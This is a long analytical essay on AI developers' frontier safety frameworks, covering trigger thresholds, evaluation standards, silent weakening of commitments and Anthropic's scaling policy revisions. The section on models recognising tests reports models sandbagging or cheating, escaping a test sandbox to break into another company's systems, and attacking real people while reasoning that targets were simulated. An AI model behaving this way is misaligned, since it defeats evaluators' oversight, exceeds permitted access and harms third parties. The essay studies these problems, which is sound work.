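In most real evaluations, the model neither clearly fails the test nor demonstrates that it is dangerous. The developer's response then depends on where its framework places the burden of proof. The framework can have the developer respond unless tests rule out the danger, or wait until there is definitive evidence of it.

Even if everyone accepts the results of Heron's uplift study, whether they trigger a response depends on the standard of proof. The study found fourteen successes against six in groups of thirty, a difference of 27 percentage points. With so few volunteers, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 points to 50. Suppose the framework defines "substantial help" as at least 20 points. If the company must respond unless it can rule out substantial help, the trigger fires, because 50 is above 20. If it responds only to definitive evidence,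 the trigger doesn't fire, because 4 is below 20.

The burden of proof also affects how carefully a company tests. A company that waits for definitive evidence of danger benefits from a small study, because a wide interval seldom proves anything. The stricter burden of ruling danger out gives the company a reason to pay for a larger study, since a small one often fails to clear a harmless model. Even a tie in Heron's trial, six against six, would leave the upper end of the interval just above 20 points, and a harmless model would get clearance only about half the time. With 63 volunteers in each group, it would get clearance about four times in five.

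Published biology studies can be read as evidence of danger or as reassurance. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If one in ten succeeded with the internet alone, about one in three would succeed with the model. But a laboratory trial of 153 people, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage task. A sceptic can reasonably object that writing a protocol isn't making a virus, while someone worried about the risk can reasonably respond that the trial was too small. If 5 percent of people succeed unaided and a model doubles that to 10 percent, a trial of this size with two equal groups would find a significant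 effect at most about one time in five.

Developers have accepted the stricter burden in some important cases, as Anthropic did when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra a year later. But a company that always applied it would have to treat every new model as dangerous once its tests could no longer rule danger out, so it has a strong incentive to relax the burden then. Anthropic's statement that its measures "do not show" a doubling in research speed puts the burden on whoever thinks the threshold is met. If Anthropic had to rule out a doubling, METR's estimate of 1.9 to 3 would count as meeting the threshold.

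### Weak tests and missing reasons

A model's score also depends on *elicitation*, the work of getting it to perform at its best. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark of software flaws, of which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71 percent in one attempt and all of them when allowed several. Anyone who had used the first result to rule out hacking ability would have been badly wrong.

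The companies' own early results had similar problems. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, although METR had earlier reported 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the two figures were not directly comparable. But the newer Sonnet 3.7 scored only 0.24 in Anthropic's tests, so who ran the test apparently mattered far more than which model was tested. Google DeepMind once raised a model's score from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by letting it make several attempts, which is how most people would use it.

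Safety training can hide an ability too, because a model that refuses a question gets no credit even if it knows the answer. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) therefore recommends that companies report test results from before and after they add safeguards. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each scored 70 to 75 percent on questions about hazardous chemistry. When the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. A threshold for dangerous ability should apply equally to both models, even though o1 was much safer to release.

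In 2025, companies often published a model's high scores without explaining why they still considered it safe. OpenAI, for instance, reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, after one of them had matched or beaten experts on several biology tests. It didn't say what result would have shown that a model had reached that point. Reporting has since improved. Anthropic now describes which weaknesses it thinks keep a model from reaching CB-2, and it lets METR criticise its arguments in public.

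In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed on the published evidence alone, and an argument like this one could clear a dangerous model just as easily as a harmless one.

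Outsiders still can't check the most important parts. In its later assessment, METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, instead complains that in its August report the company concedes several of his objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

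### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. In December 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, on its testing of models before release. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how it chooses to behave.

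A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a narrower measure from Anthropic's own audits, the share of transcripts in which investigators found signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. The share was 43 percent for Mythos 5.2 and between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result, or even in which direction, so a reader can't tell how much to discount the audit.

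Both figures come from tests of behaviour, and neither shows that Mythos 5.2 hides what it can do. But a model that recognises a capability evaluation could deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Sandbagging would damage rule-out tests most, because a failure would no longer show that the model lacks the ability. Further training can sometimes force a model to reveal a skill. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that this requires examples of the skill, and humans can't supply examples of an attack they don't know about. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects test awareness to become harder to detect as models get better at concealing it.

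A model can also spoil a rule-in test by cheating. UK AISI describes a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped an isolated hacking test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. This invalidated their scores on the intended tasks, but the break-in was much stronger evidence of hacking ability than the test could have provided.

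*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. During one of the institute's hacking tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

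### Is judgement unavoidable?

Developers defend relying on judgment by pointing out that abilities rise gradually. No single score marks when a model becomes dangerous, so somebody has to weigh the evidence. Mowshowitz, who describes Anthropic's process as gathering data and then going by "vibes", concedes that this usually leads to good decisions.

If abilities do climb in small steps, a company can still pick a line early and watch the scores approach it, just as legislators set a blood-alcohol limit even though drunkenness rises gradually. The danger is in comparing each model only with the one before. Anthropic supported its CB-2 finding for Opus 5.5 partly by noting that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. If each model were a modest 10 percent better than the last, the ninth would be more than twice as good as the first.

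Abilities may also rise less smoothly than developers expect. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a dangerous ability could arrive together with the milder one meant to give advance notice of it, or so soon afterwards that the next scheduled test comes too late. Such a jump would be a much stronger objection to fixed thresholds than gradual progress is, but it would also undermine the case for waiting to see what happens.

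The developers have a stronger case where measurement is poor. A blood-alcohol limit works because the police can measure alcohol precisely, but nobody can yet measure the speed of research inside a company that well. Some judgement is then unavoidable, though a company can still decide in advance who makes the judgement and what happens if those people can't agree.

### A test that could work as a trigger

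Heron's developer could fix most of these problems before the model finishes training. CSIS recommends that evaluators specify the harmful outcome, the kind of person attempting it, what that person already has, and which obstacle the model removes. The developer would add a cut-off, a sample large enough to show which side of it a result falls on, and a rule for results that remain unclear. The testers would need a version of Heron without its safety training, and at least as much time, skill and equipment as the attackers they have in mind. If they found signs of sandbagging or cheating, they would treat the test as unfinished, so Heron could not pass by deliberately doing badly.

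The developer also needs a rule for when its tests saturate. It could treat the trigger as met once a model passes the last rule-out test, unless a harder test is ready. A shortage of good tests would then delay the launch, which would give the company a commercial reason to build harder ones early. Evaluators who could not yet say whether Heron was dangerous would no longer have to prove that it was before anyone responded.

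## Studies of the policy texts: how triggers are worded and rewritten

Even a decisive test result triggers only the response that the developer's framework still requires when the result arrives. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, tracked individual commitments from one published version of a framework to the next and found 306 that had changed in substance. Developers had weakened or removed 230 of these (75 percent). Their accounts of the revisions often omitted such changes or described them too vaguely for readers to notice.

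### Measuring silent revision

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers, with 710 commitments in all. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however loosely, from "must" down to "may". A change to one is *material* if it alters the scope, the trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, without comparing the two texts. The account might announce the change, announce it partly (by naming the subject but not what happened to it), or be silent about it. This gives two rates:

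strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Eight of the pairs came with an account. They contain 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent, 134 partly announced and 140 announced. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as silent, is 64 percent. The lenient rate, which counts only the silent ones, is 30 percent.

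One partly announced change concerns Google DeepMind's trigger for AI that speeds up AI research. Until September 2025, the trigger was progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version has only "from historical rates". The company's announcement described its definitions as "sharpened", so a reader would learn that they had changed but not that the 2x example was gone. The change therefore raises the strict rate but not the lenient one.

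A smaller edit to the same sentence may matter more. The old trigger covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate research this much, but the new one covers only a model that "has been used" to do it. The company's model could now have this dangerous ability and not meet the trigger until the acceleration had already happened.

The results differ a good deal between developers. In the table, "weaker" includes commitments that the company removed or moved to another document.

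| Revision | Changed commitments that became weaker | Material changes not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first version to version 2 | 30 of 32 | 57% |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 of 57 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 of 60 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 of 23 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 of 16 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 of 24 | 67% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 9 of 13 | 86% |
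| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 of 15 | 71% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 of 34 | no account |

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Google DeepMind's latest revision strengthened more than it weakened, but the company's changelog clearly identified eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings. Across all developers, 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings fail the strict test. On the lenient test the gap almost closes, to 33 percent against 30. Companies leave out good and bad changes about equally often, then, but are vaguer about the bad ones they mention.

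Companies leave 18 percent of changes to triggers entirely unmentioned, the lowest share for any category, but 60 percent of changes to triggers fail the strict test. A reader usually learns that something about the triggers has changed but has to compare the texts to find out what. Of changes to the consequences of a test result, 28 percent are entirely unmentioned and 53 percent fail the strict test. Some companies disclose these changes openly. Meta's changelog records that its response to a High rating went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". OpenAI, however, added a footnote saying that models derived from one below its High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, and none of the twelve items in its changelog covers this change.

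A company can change a trigger without issuing a new version. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file containing its framework but kept the version number. The new text no longer covered models that matched but did not surpass the most advanced ones. Zhu found nine such replacements by various developers, most of which made trivial changes, such as correcting a surname.

### How much the count can prove

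The 75 percent figure excludes 173 new commitments. If they are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. The count also gives every change the same weight. OpenAI replaced a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, and this counts the same as Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six. The coding rules also classify a revision as a weakening if it strengthened one part of a commitment and weakened another, although excluding these cases only lowers the 75 percent to 70.

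The most serious limitation is that no second human coded the texts. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputes, while Claude models, made by one of the companies in the study, helped with the first pass and ran the reliability checks. Two of these models agreed closely with the final coding on which commitments had changed and in what direction. Their agreement on whether the company had announced the change was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even a tentative conclusion. Re-examining the disputed cases cut the lenient rate from 53 percent to 30, so that figure depends heavily on judgement. The strict rate barely moved, from 67 percent to 64, and the finding that most changes weaken commitments held in every check.

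### Vague from the start

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8, and the median was 18. This is a harsh standard for a young field, but a developer that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent, 20 points more than Anthropic.

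Copying one another's best practices would help companies much more with governance than with triggers. Combined, those practices would score 75 percent on governance but only 39 percent on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how a company decides what risk it will accept and turns that into thresholds. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining the risk it would tolerate. The scores cover only the written policies, and some of these are already out of date, including the Anthropic version that scored 34 percent, which the company has since replaced.

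Vague triggers are also hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* contrasts the cyber triggers of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's High threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model's help would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. The paper warns that a company can then adopt a weak trigger while claiming much the same commitment as its competitors, which puts pressure on them to weaken their own.

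Its remedy is a common minimum based on expected harm. For each kind of attack, expected harm is the number of attempts per year times the chance of success times the harm per success. The harm a model adds is the difference between expected harm with the model and without it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $10 million, for a total of $200 million a year. If a publicly available model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4 percent, the total rises to $600 million, so the model adds $400 million. If giving access only to vetted users adds a tenth as much, it adds $40 million. A common limit of $100 million would then rule out the public release but allow the restricted one.

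A company could dispute every number in that calculation, and the paper describes its own inputs as illustrative. But outsiders can at least join an argument about whether the success rate is 4 percent or 3. For biological weapons, the paper concludes that there is too little evidence to support any number.

### Wordings that leave room

The most common kind of loose wording is a standard that the policy doesn't define. OpenAI, as quoted by METR, will not deploy a model that reaches High until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires safeguards to bring the risk to "an acceptable level", and adds that they should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* calls for tighter control of a Critical model's weights "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". TheQualifier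 "commercially practicable" is the most worrying, because it allows Meta to leave out a safeguard on the grounds of cost.

Some of this vagueness is avoidable. Meta and Google DeepMind both refer to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but only Meta explains what would count. Its definition is debatable but can be checked. Roughly, models would have to reach the top of new benchmarks within six months of the benchmarks' publication, repeatedly and in several fields.

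A numerical standard can still be weak. Meta's example of acceptable performance on biological risks is a model that responds safely to at least 80 percent of dangerous requests, and to at least 40 percent when the user is trying to defeat the safeguards. At that minimum, 60 percent of attacks succeed. If attempts were independent, someone who made three would have a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

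Companies can also reinterpret numerical triggers. In 2025, xAI's criterion for deployment was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. According to the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI then argued that its coding model's MASK results raised no serious concerns because few people would use the model as a general assistant. The post points out that the criterion had no exception for intended use. By June 2026, xAI had replaced the number with unquantified "systemic risk acceptance criteria" in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), as Zhu records.

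Another kind of looseness is "may" where one would expect "will". The word is harmless when it allows extra caution, as when Google DeepMind says it may run some tests more often, but it matters when it replaces a duty. Google DeepMind once wrote that red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards, "will" lead it to update its safety case, the argument that a model's risks are acceptable. Now the safety case "may be updated" based on experience after release. Similarly, if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company says only that it will "aim to share" information with the authorities.

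Another kind of wording leaves the *response to be decided later*. Google DeepMind writes that its specific safeguards "may be determined when" a model reaches the threshold. As a buffer, it also sets earlier alert thresholds. If a model reaches one, and the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the danger still distant, its response may include moving the alert. Moving a badly placed alert is sensible, but a company under pressure to launch will find it easy to conclude that an inconvenient alert was badly placed. Setting a threshold in advance was supposed to prevent that argument.

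*Escape clauses tied to competitors* have spread across the industry. OpenAI adopted one in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. In version 3 of its RSP, Anthropic makes one promise to delay apply only when it believes it has a significant lead. Google DeepMind measures its triggers against a world without generative AI, so a rival's release doesn't affect whether a model meets them, but it can affect how the company responds. The company may count the added risk of its own release as low if similar models are already available with few safeguards, and may treat its security as adequate if it matches that of "other models with similar capabilities". It doesn't specify which other models, so arguably matching the least secure of them would be enough.

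This reasoning is hard to fault for a single company, since attackers could use the rival's model anyway, but it causes problems when every company follows it. Suppose three companies' safeguards stop 95, 90 and 60 percent of attacks, and the two stricter companies relax theirs to 60. If the third then repairs its safeguards, attackers can switch to one of the others. METR's suggested escape clause would at least require a company to announce that its work was no longer safe, while Google DeepMind's passages on rival models don't require this.

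Finally, frameworks can preserve *leaders' right to reject advice*. OpenAI's leadership can reject its safety advisers' recommendations. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and a director under that officer assign a model's risk level, decide on its deployment and confirm changes to the framework. Someone has to make the final decision, and advisers can be wrong, but this arrangement lets the same executive help decide whether a trigger has been met, whether to release the model and whether to change the trigger. Google DeepMind used to name three councils that reviewed its decisions. It now refers only to "the appropriate governance function", so outsiders can't tell who would overrule whom.

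### Learning or retreat

Companies have good reasons to revise their triggers, because the first thresholds were guesses and some were bad. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, tied a trigger to a score of 50 percent on a general programming benchmark, which a model could reach without being dangerous. Naver planned an extra assessment whenever a model's performance had increased sixfold, although a much smaller increase could make a model dangerous. Companies that kept such rules would waste effort on harmless models and could miss dangerous ones.

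Meta's original Critical threshold applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Once two companies have equally capable models, arguably neither uniquely enables an attack, so the threshold might never apply. Meta now mainly asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to an attack, which is a much better test.

In the same revision, however, Meta changed its response to a Critical rating from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calls the revised framework "more rigorous". The new framework is stricter for a model whose further development could substantially help attackers when other models offer similar help, because that model can now be rated Critical and previously it probably would not have been. But if a model uniquely enables an attack, the old framework had Meta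 pause development while it investigated, and the new one lets development continue if the risks are "within acceptable levels". Elsewhere the document sets a firmer condition, that validated safeguards must first reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The old pause would also have ended once Meta found adequate safeguards, so the difference is smaller than the labels suggest, but Meta no longer pauses by default while it looks for them.

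The stated reason for a change is informative too. If Heron's developer raises its threshold because a laboratory trial showed that novices who passed the old test still couldn't make the pathogen, the change is based on new evidence about the danger. A rival's release of a similar model may also justify a different decision, but it doesn't show that the old threshold was in the wrong place.

Learning should also tend to make a trigger more precise. A company that drops a number because it measured the wrong thing can say what it will measure instead. So Google DeepMind's removal of "2x" looks like a retreat, even though the figure was only an example and the company may have had good reason to distrust it. Version 3.1 of the company's framework looks more like learning, because it added lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm and raised the recommended security for several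 risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the new version an improvement overall, but criticises its thin section on governance and its continued reliance on internal judgement.

The overall direction of many changes is weaker evidence. If the first thresholds were honest guesses, some should have turned out too lax and others too strict, so a revision like OpenAI's, with 30 of 32 changes in one direction, is suspicious. A company might reply that it was deliberately cautious at first and expected to relax as it learned. That could explain why its promises became weaker, but not why it left so many of the changes out of its account of the revision.

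Readers can apply these tests only if they can find the changes. In Zhu's small sample, accounts of revisions that listed more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unannounced, while the length of the account made little difference. Zhu wants developers to list every material change and its direction, which goes further than the existing legal duties to publish and justify revisions. A *redline*, a copy of the framework with every edit marked, partly meets this demand. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions, though not for the largest, version 3.0. Zhu checked the redline for version 3.1 and found all five material changes marked, including two that Anthropic's written summaries had not clearly identified. For those two, readers still had to work out whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker.

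## Case report: Anthropic's safeguards and its dropped pledge to pause

In May 2025, Anthropic gave a new model the stricter protections it had promised in its framework, although it wasn't sure the model needed them. Nine months later, it withdrew a much bigger promise, to stop training and releasing models if its safeguards fell behind. The two decisions make a useful comparison because the same company made both, but pausing would have been much harder to carry out than adding protections.

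### The pledge and its footnote

The RSP sorts protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 is for models that could, for example, help someone with modest skills make a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it better understood what such models would be like. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

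Many outsiders and some employees took this as a promise to pause. One critic later recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic staff said the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

The policy had an escape clause from the start, in a footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how the clause expanded. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From October 2024 it extended to ordinary competition. If another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, but would then have to invest in making the case for regulation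 to the US government.

### A trigger that worked

The October 2024 revision, version 2.0, was looser in other ways too. For instance, after finishing one round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. But under the same revision, Anthropic now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold, so doubt counted in favour of adding protections.

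Anthropic's evidence on whether its models had reached the ASL-3 threshold was inconclusive. The models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, so those tests settled little. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available before such studies finish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and it applied ASL-3.

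The company had published its plans for ASL-3 seven months earlier, and they show how much work a promised response can involve. *Classifiers*, AI models that look for dangerous content, would check each question, and each answer as the model wrote it. Other monitors would review conversations afterwards, with a cheap model passing anything suspicious to a better one. Vetted researchers could get exemptions. To protect the weights, Anthropic planned to require several people's approval for access and to plant fake weights on its systems as bait for intruders.

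According to Anthropic, the whole standard proved feasible at a reasonable cost, and the RSP pushed it to develop better classifiers than it otherwise would have. The sequence of events supports the company's account. Anthropic had a plan before it had the dangerous model, and it didn't wait for a definitive test result. Keeping the promise also never required it to stop selling Opus 4.

### Two duties relaxed just beforehand

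Anthropic reduced its obligations in the weeks before the trigger was met. It had committed to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so Opus 4 would have required it to define the ASL-4 tests. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 2.1 of its policy, dated 31 March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

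Version 2.2 followed on 14 May, days before Anthropic activated ASL-3, and changed a footnote about which thieves the security standard had to stop. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer had to stop a skilled engineer with no ties to a foreign government who wanted to steal the weights for money.

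Anthropic called this a minor revision, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records its reasons. The biological danger that ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a *jailbreak*, a trick that defeats the safeguards, than from theft. It also thought that the employees able to steal the weights were too few to affect the risk much.

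The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a single thief who posts the weights online gives everyone an unguarded model. A company can't recall published weights, though it can patch a jailbreak. The second reason depends on how likely those few employees are to try, which Anthropic didn't estimate in the changelog.

The timing is also bad, since Anthropic eased a requirement in the same month it had to meet it. In its favour, the company published a redline, and its reasons concern the danger, not the difficulty of complying. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the old standard anyway or avoided a breach only because of the revision. Anthropic could have removed this doubt by certifying ASL-3 under the old wording before changing it.

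### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

By early 2026 another trigger was close. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the RSP required the company to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The company still published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

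Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It also dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic still promised to maintain ASL-3 whatever its competitors did, but it turned many stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry. These include security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

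Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge was the worry that it would pause alone while less careful rivals carried on. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but wanted to prepare for it. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic also said it had hoped clear thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act. Ambiguous results were enough to justify its own precautions but not to persuade others, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the higher protections might also be impossible for a company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND describes the highest of its security levels, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

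Anthropic itself gave another reason for the change. As Williams and Freund explain it, the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have obliged it to add very costly protections or even pause. This is the weakness that the arithmetic of promise-keeping predicts. Anthropic could also have fixed the incentive by letting someone else make the declaration, rather than by removing the required response.

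### The argument over version 3.0

Some critics answered that the conditional promise had been the whole point of the RSP, that people had made career decisions because of it, and that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can delete the commitment when it likes. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. He has a point about the escape clause, which anyone could have read. But his reply is harder to reconcile with what staff were telling people in conversation, because an employee who says the company is tied to the mast is describing a binding commitment.

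Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later warmed to it. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release will cause much less of a scandal than breaking the old pledge would have. They also fear that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new transparency. However, they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they think less has been lost than it appears.

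They like the two additions. A *Risk Report*, due every three to six months, sets out how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are, including some it uses only internally, and why it believes the benefits justify the risk. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists safety goals with dates. Neither requires the company to stop anything, and Anthropic mostly evaluates itself. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out a lot, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, requests a review.

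Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, keep it but use its escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot.

The new policy leaves this temptation in place. Anthropic may still defend a release by pointing to the risks that rivals' models already pose, although its board and the Trust must then approve the Risk Report. That is a good safeguard, but the old policy could have included it just as easily. Honesty is a stronger reason for dropping the pledge. If the leaders already knew they wouldn't pause, keeping the pledge would have misled regulators, recruits and competitors, and more people would have relied on it the longer it stood.

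### What is left of the promise to delay

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy, from July, as current. An appendix contains two promises to delay, both limited to models that cross the automated-research threshold. The first applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this", but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

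The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument for its own model. Anthropic will then wait until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic has promised to wait if it is far ahead, or if all its close rivals are careful. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one company is careless, which is roughly the situation people worry about. Even if all its close rivals were careful, the second promise wouldn't apply unless Anthropic had strong evidence of it.

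### Mythos Preview and restraint without a trigger

A danger soon arose for which the new system had no threshold. In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking results met no trigger in the RSP. Earlier versions of the policy had at least listed cyber operations as an ability under assessment, but version 3.0 had removed the reference two months before.

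What the policy did contain was permission. Version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, made explicit that Anthropic remains free to hold back a model whenever it thinks this appropriate. The company used that freedom, and the restriction proved to be more than a one-off. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic again limited access to vetted users and gave everyone else Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards. (The US government, by contrast, ordered the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June.)

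Anthropic's leaders saw a danger and responded to it without a written rule requiring them to, which counts against the view that companies act only when such a rule makes them. Waiting for a formal threshold would have been worse. But they would have broken no promise by releasing Mythos Preview to everyone, and leaders who succeed them with other priorities could do so with the next model. Anthropic revised the RSP three more times between late April and July without adding a cyber threshold, even though it then had a working example of both the danger and a response, which made an if-then commitment about as easy to write as one can be.

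### From the August report to the November filing

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was a bigger test of whether transparency could replace the pledge. According to Axios, the report would not require a pause if Anthropic followed its safeguards. The policy fits that reading, except in the two cases in the appendix. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to train or release next, and no level of risk in the report obliges them to stop.

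Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents in hacking tests. It then released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. "Low" may well have been the right rating, and a low risk is hardly a reason to stop, but the policy attaches no response to the change, so a reader can't tell how many more steps up the scale would trigger one.

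The report also estimated how much AI had sped up the company's research. Anthropic publicly put the acceleration below the threshold of a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the private version of the report, calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

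A week before that date, Anthropic had narrowed the definition. Under version 3.4, the threshold is no longer met if AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be while the overall pace holds steady or slows. Anthropic justified the change in terms of the danger, arguing that the threshold should capture progress that feeds on itself, whereas a steady pace might simply continue. But this was the third definition in five months, in the area where Anthropic was closest to a trigger, and outsiders following the company's progress had to keep changing what they measured.

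Anthropic then declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner traces the wording through successive drafts of the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. On 2 November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR (2026) likewise thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's two judgements are compatible because the definition allows it to count a doubling that it expects.

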